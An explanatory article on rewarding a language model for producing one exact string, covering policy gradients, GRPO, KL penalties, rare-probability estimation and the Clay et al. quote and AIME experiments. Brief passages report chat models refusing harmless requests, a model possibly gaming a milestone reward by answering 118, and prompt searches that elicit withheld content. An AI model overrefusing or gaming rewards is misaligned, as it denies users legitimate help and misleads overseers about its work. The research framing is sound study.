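# Training language models by reinforcement to produce a chosen string, and why unlikely strings are hard to reach

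## Rewarding a language model for one chosen string

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring rule gives that output a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to improve their mathematics, code and style of answering. A much smaller version rewards the model only for producing one exact piece of text, the target string. The target could be a line from a film or a typing exercise such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog".

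Training a model to produce a chosen string is easy if the model already produces it occasionally. If the string is very unlikely, the same procedure can run indefinitely without the model learning anything, and the formula for the update shows why.

### Tokens and the probability of a string

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Sampling generates text by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, appending it, and running the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token every time.

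The probability of a whole string is the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output, $T$ is the number of tokens in $y$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, uses the fox sentence as an example, counting each of its nine words as one token in a vocabulary of 32,000. If every token were equally likely, the sentence's probability would be about $2.84 \times 10^{-41}$.

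No trained model spreads its probability that evenly, but the product still shrinks quickly. A string of nine tokens with probability 0.99 each has a probability of 91%. At 0.5 each, the probability is one in 512, and at 0.1 each, it is one in a billion. A single unlikely token can make the whole string unlikely. Eight tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.0001 give a probability of less than one in ten thousand. Because such small numbers are awkward to compute with, practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

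The last step of the model's computation, the softmax, gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can in theory produce any string. Training depends on how likely the model is to produce the chosen string.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over actions. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, treat each token as one action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many implementations treat the whole output as a single action, which makes sense when the score arrives only at the end. Either way, training repeats four steps.

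1. Take a prompt from the training set. For a single target string, one prompt can be enough.
2. Sample a complete output from the current model. This is a rollout.
3. Score it. An exact-match reward pays 1 if the whole target string appears and 0 otherwise.
4. Adjust the weights so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely, then start again with the adjusted model.

Each round samples from the updated model, so gains in the target's probability compound. If one update doubles that probability, the next batch of rollouts will contain about twice as many hits. After a batch with no hits, the target is no more likely to appear in the next one.

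### The policy-gradient update

Step 4 usually relies on a policy gradient, which raises the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to how well they scored. Write $J(\theta)$ for the average reward that the model earns. Its gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

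The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change to the weights that would make output $y$ more likely. The formula multiplies that change by the reward $r(x,y)$ and averages over the model's own outputs.

With an exact-match reward the formula becomes very simple. The average reward is just the probability of the target string $y^*$. Call it $p$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = p \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

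so the average push towards the target is proportional to how likely the target already is. In an actual run the push comes in lumps. Most batches contribute nothing when $p$ is small, and a rare batch with a hit contributes a full-sized step.

These lumps make the gradient noisy. The standard remedy is to replace the reward $r$ with $r - b$, where $b$ is a baseline, commonly the average reward of the batch. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the particular output, because $b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. The difference $r - b$, called the advantage, measures how much better an output did than usual. Training then makes outputs with rewards above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely.

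Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) builds its baseline from a group of rollouts on the same prompt. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second large model to predict the baseline, and GRPO saves the memory that this model would take. For each rollout $i$ in the group it computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

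and applies that advantage to every token of the rollout. It also keeps PPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one round of updates can shift the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts. If exactly one rollout hits the target string, the average reward is 1/64, the hit gets an advantage of about 7.9, and each miss gets about −0.13. If none hits, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A later variant drops the division by the standard deviation, which would cut the lone hit's advantage from 7.9 to 0.98. Lambert points out that this change weakens the signal from prompts where only a few samples succeed, which is always the case when the target string is rare.

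### The KL penalty

Reward alone can pull a model a long way from ordinary language. Many training runs therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the trained model for drifting away from it:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

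The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the trained model's outputs. It grows when the trained model often produces text that has very low probability under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the training objective penalizes this divergence.

The penalty can be large when the target string is rare. A model that always produces a string with starting probability $p_0$ has a divergence of $\log(1/p_0)$ from the starting model, or about 13.8 for a one-in-a-million string. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the odds of the target by $e^{1/\beta}$ when the reward is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, which raises the probability of a one-in-a-million string to roughly 2%. Further training on the same objective would not raise it higher,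 however often the sampler found the target. A low final success rate may therefore be due to $\beta$ rather than the model.

The penalty is also optional. Lambert reports that many training runs with automatically checkable rewards now switch it off entirely.

### Supervised fine-tuning needs no lucky sample

Supervised fine-tuning is a much more direct way to make a model produce a known string. It raises the probability of example texts, with no sampling and no reward. Its loss for one target is $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, so each step moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$.

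*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gradients in the same notation. Both contain the gradient of a log-probability. Fine-tuning evaluates it on a text from the training data, whereas reinforcement learning evaluates it on a text sampled from the model and multiplies it by the reward. For a single target with an exact-match reward, the average reinforcement gradient is therefore the fine-tuning gradient multiplied by $p$, the model's probability of producing the target. *GFT* (2026) derives the same relation in reverse, showing that supervised fine-tuning on one text equals a policy gradient with an exact-match reward if each sample is also weighted by $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which cancels $p$. For a string with a probability of one in a million, the fine-tuning gradient is a million times as large as the average reinforcement gradient.

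The equivalence between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is algebraic. In practice, the text is already in the data for fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the model has to generate it before it can be rewarded. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) describes the general effect. Updates from a model's own samples mostly strengthen sequences that were already probable, and improbable ones receive very little gradient.

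Removing the luck of sampling an answer does not fix this problem. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses a reward for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Instead of sampling an answer and checking it, the method computes the probability of the correct answer and uses it as the reward. If that probability starts almost at zero, the model still learns nothing. The paper also studies the logarithm of the probability as a reward, which removes the factor $p$ from the gradient.

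So fine-tuning is the better choice for someone who has the weights, knows the string and only wants the model to produce it. In the movie-quote experiment by Clay and colleagues, fine-tuning alone raised one model's hit rate from zero in 10,000 samples to 43%.

### Reasons to use reinforcement anyway

Researchers reward a model for one chosen string partly because the task makes a good test bed. Clay and colleagues chose a target string because they could measure its probability precisely and easily check whether the model had produced it. On a realistic task such as competition mathematics, many different outputs count as correct, and it is hard to estimate how likely the model was, before training, to find one. With a single string, a researcher can set the starting probability, change the reward and observe the effect.

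Reinforcement learning also needs only scores. The scoring rule can be any program, even one that isn't differentiable, and nobody has to supply a correct answer to imitate. This doesn't help when the target string is already known, but it matters for the tasks that the string stands in for, where a checker can recognise a good output but no one has written one down.

A third reason is auditing, since an auditor may want to find outputs that a model produces very rarely. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, observe that a one-in-a-million failure is serious for a system that answers billions of queries. They also describe the reverse of the rare-target problem, in which ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it, which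 happens less often as training succeeds.

They illustrated this with a small model, DistilGPT2, using one prompt and outputs of at most two tokens. These outputs were short enough to calculate the total probability of a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. The researchers' own method reduced it much further by training a second language model to find low-scoring outputs and using its samples to lower their probability. A learned sampler can therefore keep finding outputs that the original model has almost stopped producing.

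### Training the weights or training the prompt

Two different tasks go by the description "use reinforcement learning to make a model produce a string".

In one setup, the prompt $x$ stays fixed and training changes the weights $\theta$. The language model is the policy, its tokens are the actions, and the result is a different model.

In the other setup, the language model stays frozen and training changes the prompt. The policy is a distribution over prompts, $q_\phi(x)$, with its own adjustable parameters $\phi$. A rollout consists of a prompt drawn from $q_\phi$ and the frozen model's reply, and the reward depends on whether the reply matches the target string. The policy gradient has the same form, with $\nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(x)$ in place of the gradient of the language model's log-probability. The action space is the set of prompts the policy can produce, which might be free text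 or a short list.

Fine-tuning can't easily replace reinforcement learning in the prompt task, because the prompt that elicits the target string is unknown and there is no example to imitate. Scores may be the only training signal available, especially when the frozen model can be reached only through a company's interface that returns only text.

If a trained prompt makes the model produce the string, the model could already produce it without any change to its weights. Training the weights may not show this, because the training itself may have put the string there.

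### The direct request

An obvious shortcut in prompt training is to tell the model to output the target string, with the string written out in the instruction. This direct request is the baseline for both tasks. If it already works, a learned prompt that also works is not a new finding, and the model has very little left to learn from a reinforcement run that starts with that request.

But direct requests can fail, for several unrelated reasons. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may continue the request instead of following it. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany. Patel also lists poor instruction-following among the ordinary shortcomings of base models.

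Chat models, by contrast, can refuse harmless requests because developers train them on examples of refusing harmful ones. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. They could also have refused to produce a harmless target string containing the word "kill". A refusal may come from outside the model's weights. Lambert points to the hidden instructions that a company places before the conversation, and to separate filters that intercept prompts and replies.

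Under a strict match, a reply fails if it opens with "Sure, here it is", adds quotation marks or corrects a deliberate misspelling, even though a human reader would say it fulfilled the request.

None of these failures means that the string has zero probability. Suppose a chat model begins its reply with the first word of a refusal 99.9% of the time, and otherwise copies the string almost perfectly. The string has a probability of at most one in a thousand. Greedy decoding will never produce it, and a handful of sampled replies probably won't include it either. But one in a thousand is a workable starting point for reinforcement learning, because a few thousand rollouts should include some hits. A direct-request baseline should therefore sample many replies and count the matches, since a single refusal is almost equally likely whether the string's probability is one in a thousand or one in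 a trillion.

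## How likely the target is before training

The starting probability is the chance that the policy produces the target string in one rollout before training. Counting matches among sampled replies gives a rough estimate. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate it directly, even when the string is far too unlikely to appear in the samples.

### Scoring a string without sampling it

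A technique called teacher forcing measures how likely the target string is before training. The model runs once over the prompt followed by the target string and gives the probability of each target token given everything before it. The target supplies every next token, so no sampling is involved. The logarithms of these probabilities sum to $\log p$, the log-probability of the string.

A string can be unlikely even when none of its tokens is especially surprising on its own. If each of five tokens has a probability of 10%, their log probabilities add up to 5 × ln 0.1, or about −11.5, so the whole string has a probability of one in 100,000.

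Sampling takes more compute and gives less information. In the movie-quote experiment by Clay and colleagues, one model produced no matches in 10,000 samples. This rules out probabilities above about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't distinguish between probabilities below that. Wu and Hilton (2024) make the general point in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when a probability is well below $1/n$, a count over $n$ samples is almost always zero, whether the probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

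### Why the two methods can disagree

One text can correspond to several token sequences. A tokeniser has a standard way of splitting "chocolates", but a sampled output may spell the word with shorter tokens from the vocabulary. A reward that checks the finished text accepts any of these splits. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits, so scoring only the standard one gives a lower bound. A stray space between the prompt and the target can also change the split and therefore the score.

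Teacher forcing gives the probability that the output begins with the target string. If the reward requires the output to stop there, this must be multiplied by the probability of the end-of-text token. If the reward accepts the string anywhere in the output, as the one used by Clay and colleagues does, the probability of success is higher, because "Here is the quote:" followed by the quote also counts.

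A mixture of sampling and exact scoring can handle this case. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) used one on small models trained to play text puzzles in which a key usually opens a locked chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. In some models, the switch to the hammer was as rare as one in 100,000 decisions. To estimate the chance that a model would switch in time and win, the researchers sampled the common moves and calculated the exact probability of the rare one at each decision point. For a target string, one can sample ordinary outputs and calculate, at every position, the probability that the string starts there. Adding up these probabilities within each output and averaging the totals estimates the expected number of occurrences, which is never less than the chance that the string appears at all.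 The estimate can still be too low if the string depends on an opening that the samples miss.

Sampling at a temperature of $\tau$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If one token has a probability of 1% and another has the remaining 99%, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the first token's probability to 0.01%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 9%. These changes multiply over several tokens. Some samplers also discard the least likely tokens at each step, which can reduce the target's probability to zero. A score calculated at temperature 1 therefore applies only to rollouts sampled at temperature 1 with no tokens discarded.

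Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it can miss a string that the model often produces when sampled. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained models to find the parity of a list of bits, meaning whether the count of one kind of bit is odd or even. Some training examples showed the working and the rest gave only the answer. When a quarter of the examples showed the working, greedy decoding produced only short answers, which were right about half the time, as guesses would be. Sampling from the same models at temperature 1 produced the full, correct working about a quarter of the time, though a greedy test would have put its probability at zero.

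A string's probability depends on the prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a particular prompt produces a given behaviour, and they found that it varies enormously between prompts asking for the same thing. A starting probability is therefore useful only if it is measured on the prompt that training will use.

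### The wait for a first success

While the policy stays unchanged, each rollout is an independent trial with success probability $p$. The mean number of rollouts up to and including the first success is $1/p$, and the chance of at least one success in $N$ rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The first two probabilities in the table are close to the measured starting points of two models in the movie-quote experiment.

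| Starting probability | Mean rollouts to first success | Chance of a success in 8 rollouts | Chance of a success in 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 29 | 25% | 99.99% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 3.9% | 72% |
| One in a million | 1 million | 0.0008% | 0.026% |
| One in a trillion | 1 trillion | 1 in 125 billion | 1 in 3.9 billion |

At 1,000 rollouts a second, a million rollouts take about 17 minutes and a trillion take about 32 years. The number needed for a first success also varies widely around its mean of $1/p$. About 37% of runs will still have no success after $1/p$ rollouts, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about $3/p$ rollouts.

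One success is rarely enough to train on. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used GRPO, which compares rollouts within a group, so they counted the groups containing at least one success with the rare action. For a single prompt and $G$ groups of $N$ rollouts, the expected number is $G\,(1-(1-p)^N)$. They calculated the equivalent figure for 400 training runs before the runs began, and it predicted which ones would learn to switch tools. Runs with about 10 expected successful groups had a one-in-ten chance of learning, those with 35 had even odds, and those with 80 had a nine-in-ten chance.

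The count explains why small groups worked better than large ones. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned when the groups had 4 attempts each, but only one of ten did when they had 256. A second success in a group adds little, so large groups waste some of their successes. The researchers also used the count to predict how many runs would learn with more computing. One switch was so rare that no run learned it on the normal budget. With four or eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, and the prediction was 15.1.

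If the same threshold applied to a string with a starting probability of 0.5%, even odds would take about 7,100 rollouts in groups of 8, or 12,400 in groups of 256. For a one-in-a-million string, it would take 35 million. The way of counting should carry over better than the figure of 35, which comes from one puzzle and one training recipe, with models of at most 85 million parameters. Lower learning rates doubled or tripled that figure. The familiar key in the puzzle also competed with the hammer because it earned reward most of the time, whereas an exact-match reward for a single string rewards nothing else.

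### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Teacher forcing gives the exact probability of one string after one prompt. It is not enough when many different outputs count as a success, or when we want to know how often a whole population of prompts produces the target. Listing every possibility soon becomes impractical as outputs get longer. Zhao and colleagues had to check about 50,000 first tokens to get an exact total for their two-token outputs. For three-token outputs, they would have had to check about 2.5 billion two-token beginnings.

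Wu and Hilton studied how often randomly generated prompts make a chosen token the most likely next token in models of one, two and four layers. They measured the true probabilities by brute force on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls.

Their more successful approach was importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from the original distribution $d$, it draws them from another distribution $q$ that favours the rare event, and corrects for the change:

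$$\Pr_{x \sim d}[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right]$$

An input that is 1,000 times more common under $q$ than under $d$ counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is correct on average, but it is zero if the search never finds an input that triggers the event. The alternative method records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would yield the token. This method needs no example of the event. In the experiments, it did worse than the first method but better than plain sampling.

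*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to the same small models. This method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. An event with a probability of one in a billion might become nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given that the previous step happened. The method keeps a population of simulated activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies and perturbs the rest, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the estimated probability. Teacher forcing similarly splits a string's probability into conditional probabilities, one per token, but the model gives each one exactly.

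The newer method was less biased than the earlier activation method and performed better on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it could perform better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Both methods depend on how well a simplified distribution matches the model's real activations. So far, this research has covered only single tokens and very small models.

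Jones and colleagues worked with larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated up to 100,000 prompts asking for information that the models should withhold, and used teacher forcing to calculate the probability $p_i$ that each prompt $i$ would produce one fixed sentence. If each of $n$ prompts gets one reply, the sentence appears at least once with probability $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. This is the waiting formula with a different probability for each prompt, and its value usually depends mostly on the few prompts with the highest $p_i$.

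The researchers then tested whether a small sample of prompts could predict the probabilities of those exceptional prompts. They converted each probability into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 prompts and extended it to predict the highest probability among as many as 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A line fitted to only ten points is uncertain, and the prediction applies only to more prompts of the same kind. A prompt found by reinforcement learning comes from a different distribution and could make the target much more likely.

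### Coverage and average loss

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what a model must have learned before training on rewards can work. Their answer is coverage, which measures how often the model gives a good response far too little probability. If $\pi$ is a distribution of good responses and $\hat\pi$ is the model, then

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

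The number is the share of good responses that the model makes at least $N$ times rarer than $\pi$ does, so lower is better, despite the name. With one prompt and one target string, $\pi$ gives the target a probability of 1 and the ratio is $1/p$, so the model covers the string at $N$ samples if $p$ is greater than $1/N$.

The paper proves that coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. The reward lost by using on the order of $N$ samples is proportional to $\text{Cov}_N$. The paper describes the need for coverage in reinforcement learning as widely believed but less well understood.

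The principle is that training a model to predict the next token also tends to give it good coverage of its training data. The proof shows that coverage can improve faster than the average prediction loss, and that the guarantee does not get worse just because the texts are longer. The theorem assumes that some setting of the model could match the data distribution exactly. The guarantee does not apply to text missing from the data, so the model is far more likely to cover a famous film quote than a string of random characters.

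Average loss can mislead because the success of sampling depends on the worst cases. For example, suppose Model A gives each of two target strings a probability of 1%, for an average loss of 4.6, while Model B gives one string 90% and the other one in 5,000, for an average loss of 4.3. Model B has the lower loss, but 256 rollouts have only a 5% chance of producing its rare string, compared with 92% for either string under Model A. Chen and colleagues saw this while training a model on a graph-reasoning task. The model's divergence from the data kept improving, but its coverage at times got worse. The problem disappears with a single string and a single prompt, since the total loss on the string is exactly $-\log p$, where $p$ is the string's probability.

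### Theorems on the number of samples

A sampler needs about $1/p$ draws to find the target, but a cleverer learning algorithm might conceivably need fewer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a setting very close to the exact-match task, in which each prompt has one correct response and only that response earns a reward. If the starting model gives the correct response a probability of $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient can raise it to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

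$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. The margin $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's features separate the correct next token from the others. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm limited to the starting model and this kind of reward can do substantially better in the worst case.

If the starting model is no better than uniform guessing, $1/\alpha$ becomes $k^T$ for a vocabulary of $k$ tokens and a response of $T$ tokens. For the nine-word fox sentence and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is about $3.5 \times 10^{40}$. Rewarding each correct token as the model generates it would reduce the dependence to roughly $T \times k$, or 288,000. The proofs apply to a simplified model in which only the last layer learns and a perfect solution exists. They show how the number of rollouts grows, but don't predict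 how many a real chatbot would need.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs: drawing text from the model and checking its reward. They define a coverage coefficient, $C_{\text{cov}}$, as the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response over its starting value. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and a maximum reward of $R_{\max}$, the number of draws must be at least on the order of

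$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

The second term is the limit that the KL penalty sets on how much training can raise the target's odds, a factor of about 22,000 in the earlier example. Once the bound reaches that limit, it stops growing, however rare the string is. It levels off because the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives rarer strings a lower probability, not because the search is any easier.

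Some algorithms explore deliberately and can learn from few reward checks regardless of coverage, provided that the best policy depends on a modest number of known features. An arbitrary string has no such structure, and checking for an exact match takes almost no compute, so the number of draws is the quantity that matters here.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of their parity task where a share $p$ of the training examples show the working, about $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ rounds of reinforcement are enough. The number of rounds is logarithmic because worked answers are always right and short guesses are right half the time, so keeping only the correct outputs roughly doubles the odds of a worked answer in each round. Twenty doublings would raise odds of one in a million to about even. But the theorem covers only the number of rounds, and the first round still needs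 on the order of $1/p$ samples to include some worked answers.

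## Exact-match and partial-credit rewards compared

A model learns nothing from an exact-match reward until it samples the whole target string. With partial credit, near misses also earn reward, so training can start from outputs the model already produces. Clay and colleagues compared the two rewards on the same string with the same models, then repeated the comparison on a mathematics problem.

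### The film quote and the models

The target string was "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get", a 68-character version, without capitals or punctuation, of a line from *Forrest Gump*. The four models came from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

The researchers made two altered copies of each model. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the first, SFT+, on film dialogue. The target quote made up 20% of the examples, and the rest were random film quotes, included so that the model would not forget how to write anything else. They trained the second, SFT−, the opposite way, to make the target quote less likely. They drew 10,000 samples from each version before and after reinforcement learning and counted the ones that contained the quote.

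### The two reward formulas

The exact-match reward is highest when the output is the quote and nothing else:

$$r_{\text{exact}}(y) = \begin{cases} \max\left(0.5,\; 1 - \dfrac{s}{M}\right) & \text{if } y \text{ contains } y^* \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the number of tokens generated beyond the quote, and $M$ is the maximum the model may generate. With a limit of 100 tokens, ten extra tokens would reduce the reward to 0.9. This penalty discourages rambling, and the floor of 0.5 means that even a very long hit earns much more than a miss.

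The partial-credit reward uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of the output and the first $j$ characters of the target. Then $D(i,0)=i$, $D(0,j)=j$, and every other value is the cheapest of three options:

$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 & \text{(delete a character)} \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insert a character)} \\ D(i-1,j-1) + [\,y_i \neq y^*_j\,] & \text{(keep or replace a character)} \end{cases}$$

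The square bracket equals 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. To turn "going" into "gonna", for example, keep the first two letters, replace "i" with "n", keep the next "n" and replace "g" with "a". That makes two edits. The reward divides the distance by the length of the longer string:

$$r_{\text{edit}}(y) = 1 - \frac{D(y,y^*)}{\max(|y|,|y^*|)}$$

Under the partial-credit reward, "going" would score $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$ against "gonna". The first half of the film quote, "life is like a box of chocolates", lacks 36 of the target's 68 characters and scores 0.47, compared with zero under the exact-match reward.

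### Results on the quote

The table gives the share of samples containing the quote for the four unmodified models.

| Model | Before training | After exact-match training | After edit-distance training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the exact-match reward, Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 training steps and then improved quickly. The SFT+ models started between 8% and 43% and finished between 92.5% and 100%. All four SFT− models started at zero and stayed there under both rewards.

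Under exact match, Qwen3-1.7B rose from about 48 hits per 10,000 samples to about 1,000, according to a table by Clay and colleagues, although they write that it "failed entirely". The model was learning slowly and might have improved more in a longer run. The KL penalty probably didn't limit it. Qwen2-7B's odds of producing the quote rose about 27,000-fold, and if the penalty was equally strong in both runs, the same increase in odds would have taken Qwen3-1.7B's hit rate above 99%.

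Partial credit clearly helped the two small models, raising the final hit rate almost fivefold for Qwen3-1.7B and tenfold for Qwen2-1.5B compared with exact match. Qwen2-7B didn't need partial credit. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the tables give one figure per condition, with no range over repeated runs.

### A competition problem with five milestones

The second test used a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It asks how many pairs of integers $(x,y)$, both between −100 and 100, satisfy

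$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factorises into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include $(0,0)$, so the answer is $67+51-1=117$.

The exact-match reward was 1 for a final answer of 117 and 0 for anything else. For partial credit, a 32-billion-parameter language model judged which of five milestones each finished solution had reached.

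| Milestone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Starts a correct approach, such as factorising | 0.05 |
| Finds the correct relationships between $x$ and $y$ | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counts the solutions correctly for at least one factor | 0.15 |
| Subtracts the duplicate at $(0,0)$ | 0.25 |

The milestone weights increase because, with equal rewards, a model might complete three easy steps and stop, since going further would risk a mistake for little extra reward. Completing all five milestones earns a total reward of 0.6, as does the near-miss answer 118. The correct answer earns 1 regardless of how many milestones the model completes.

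Two penalties discourage gaming the reward. A solution that repeats itself without reaching the right answer loses 0.3, and one that doesn't put its final answer in the required box loses 0.5. The total can't fall below zero. Because the scoring program reads the answer only from the box, a complete solution with an unboxed 117 would score at most 0.1.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, and tested each version on 128 samples.

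| Starting model | Before training | After exact-match training | After milestone training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT+ | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| SFT− | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With exact-match rewards, the unmodified model rose from 5 correct answers to 13 out of only 128 samples, which could be partly luck. With milestone rewards it rose to 118, an increase far too large to be luck. Its final score of 92.2% is only seven answers above the SFT+ model's 86.7%, which is weak evidence that it ended up better.

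The SFT− model never gave the correct answer, but its average milestone reward rose to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But answering 118 also gives a reward of 0.6, which is the maximum for a wrong answer. An average close to 0.6 therefore means that almost every solution received this maximum, either by reaching all five milestones or by answering 118. Counting the final answers would show which of these happened. A model whose earlier fine-tuning had discouraged the answer 117 might well learn to answer 118 instead.

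### Whether partial credit taught new behaviour

Clay and colleagues present these results as evidence against the popular view that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing answers more frequent. They conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that has "negligible support" in the starting model.

The experiments show that partial credit can usefully turn a rare behaviour into a common one when exact match makes slow progress. In the successful cases, the model already produced the behaviour occasionally. The quote appeared in one of every 200 samples from Qwen3-1.7B, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had solved the AIME problem five times in 128 attempts. Every case that started at zero stayed there, so the experiments don't show that partial credit can teach a model to produce something that never appeared in its initial samples.

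The researchers also observed that the trained model's solutions took different routes from the solution used to fine-tune SFT+. This shows that the model wasn't copying that text, which the unmodified model had never trained on anyway. Showing that the routes were new would require comparing them with the five correct solutions the model produced before training.

A famous quote is also a poor test of whether training can reach an implausible string, because models tend to cover text from their training data (the coverage principle). Once a model has written "life is like a box of", the next word is easy to guess, so partial credit for the opening can lead the model to produce the rest of the quote. In a random string of 68 characters, getting the first ten right would not make the eleventh easier to guess.

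Even Qwen3-8B, which scored zero, may have learned the quote but rarely produced it in response to the training prompt. After fine-tuning, it had the highest hit rate of the four SFT+ models, at 42.8%. Measuring the quote's probability with teacher forcing could settle the question.

The best counter-evidence comes from mathematics. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, break a reference solution into intermediate results and reward the model for each one it reaches. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts at a limit of 8,000 tokens. In one run they cut the limit to 4,000 tokens, where the success rate was zero, so all the reward came from intermediate results. When they then allowed 16,000 tokens, this model did better than one trained at the 8,000-token limit, and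 better than the strongest competing method.

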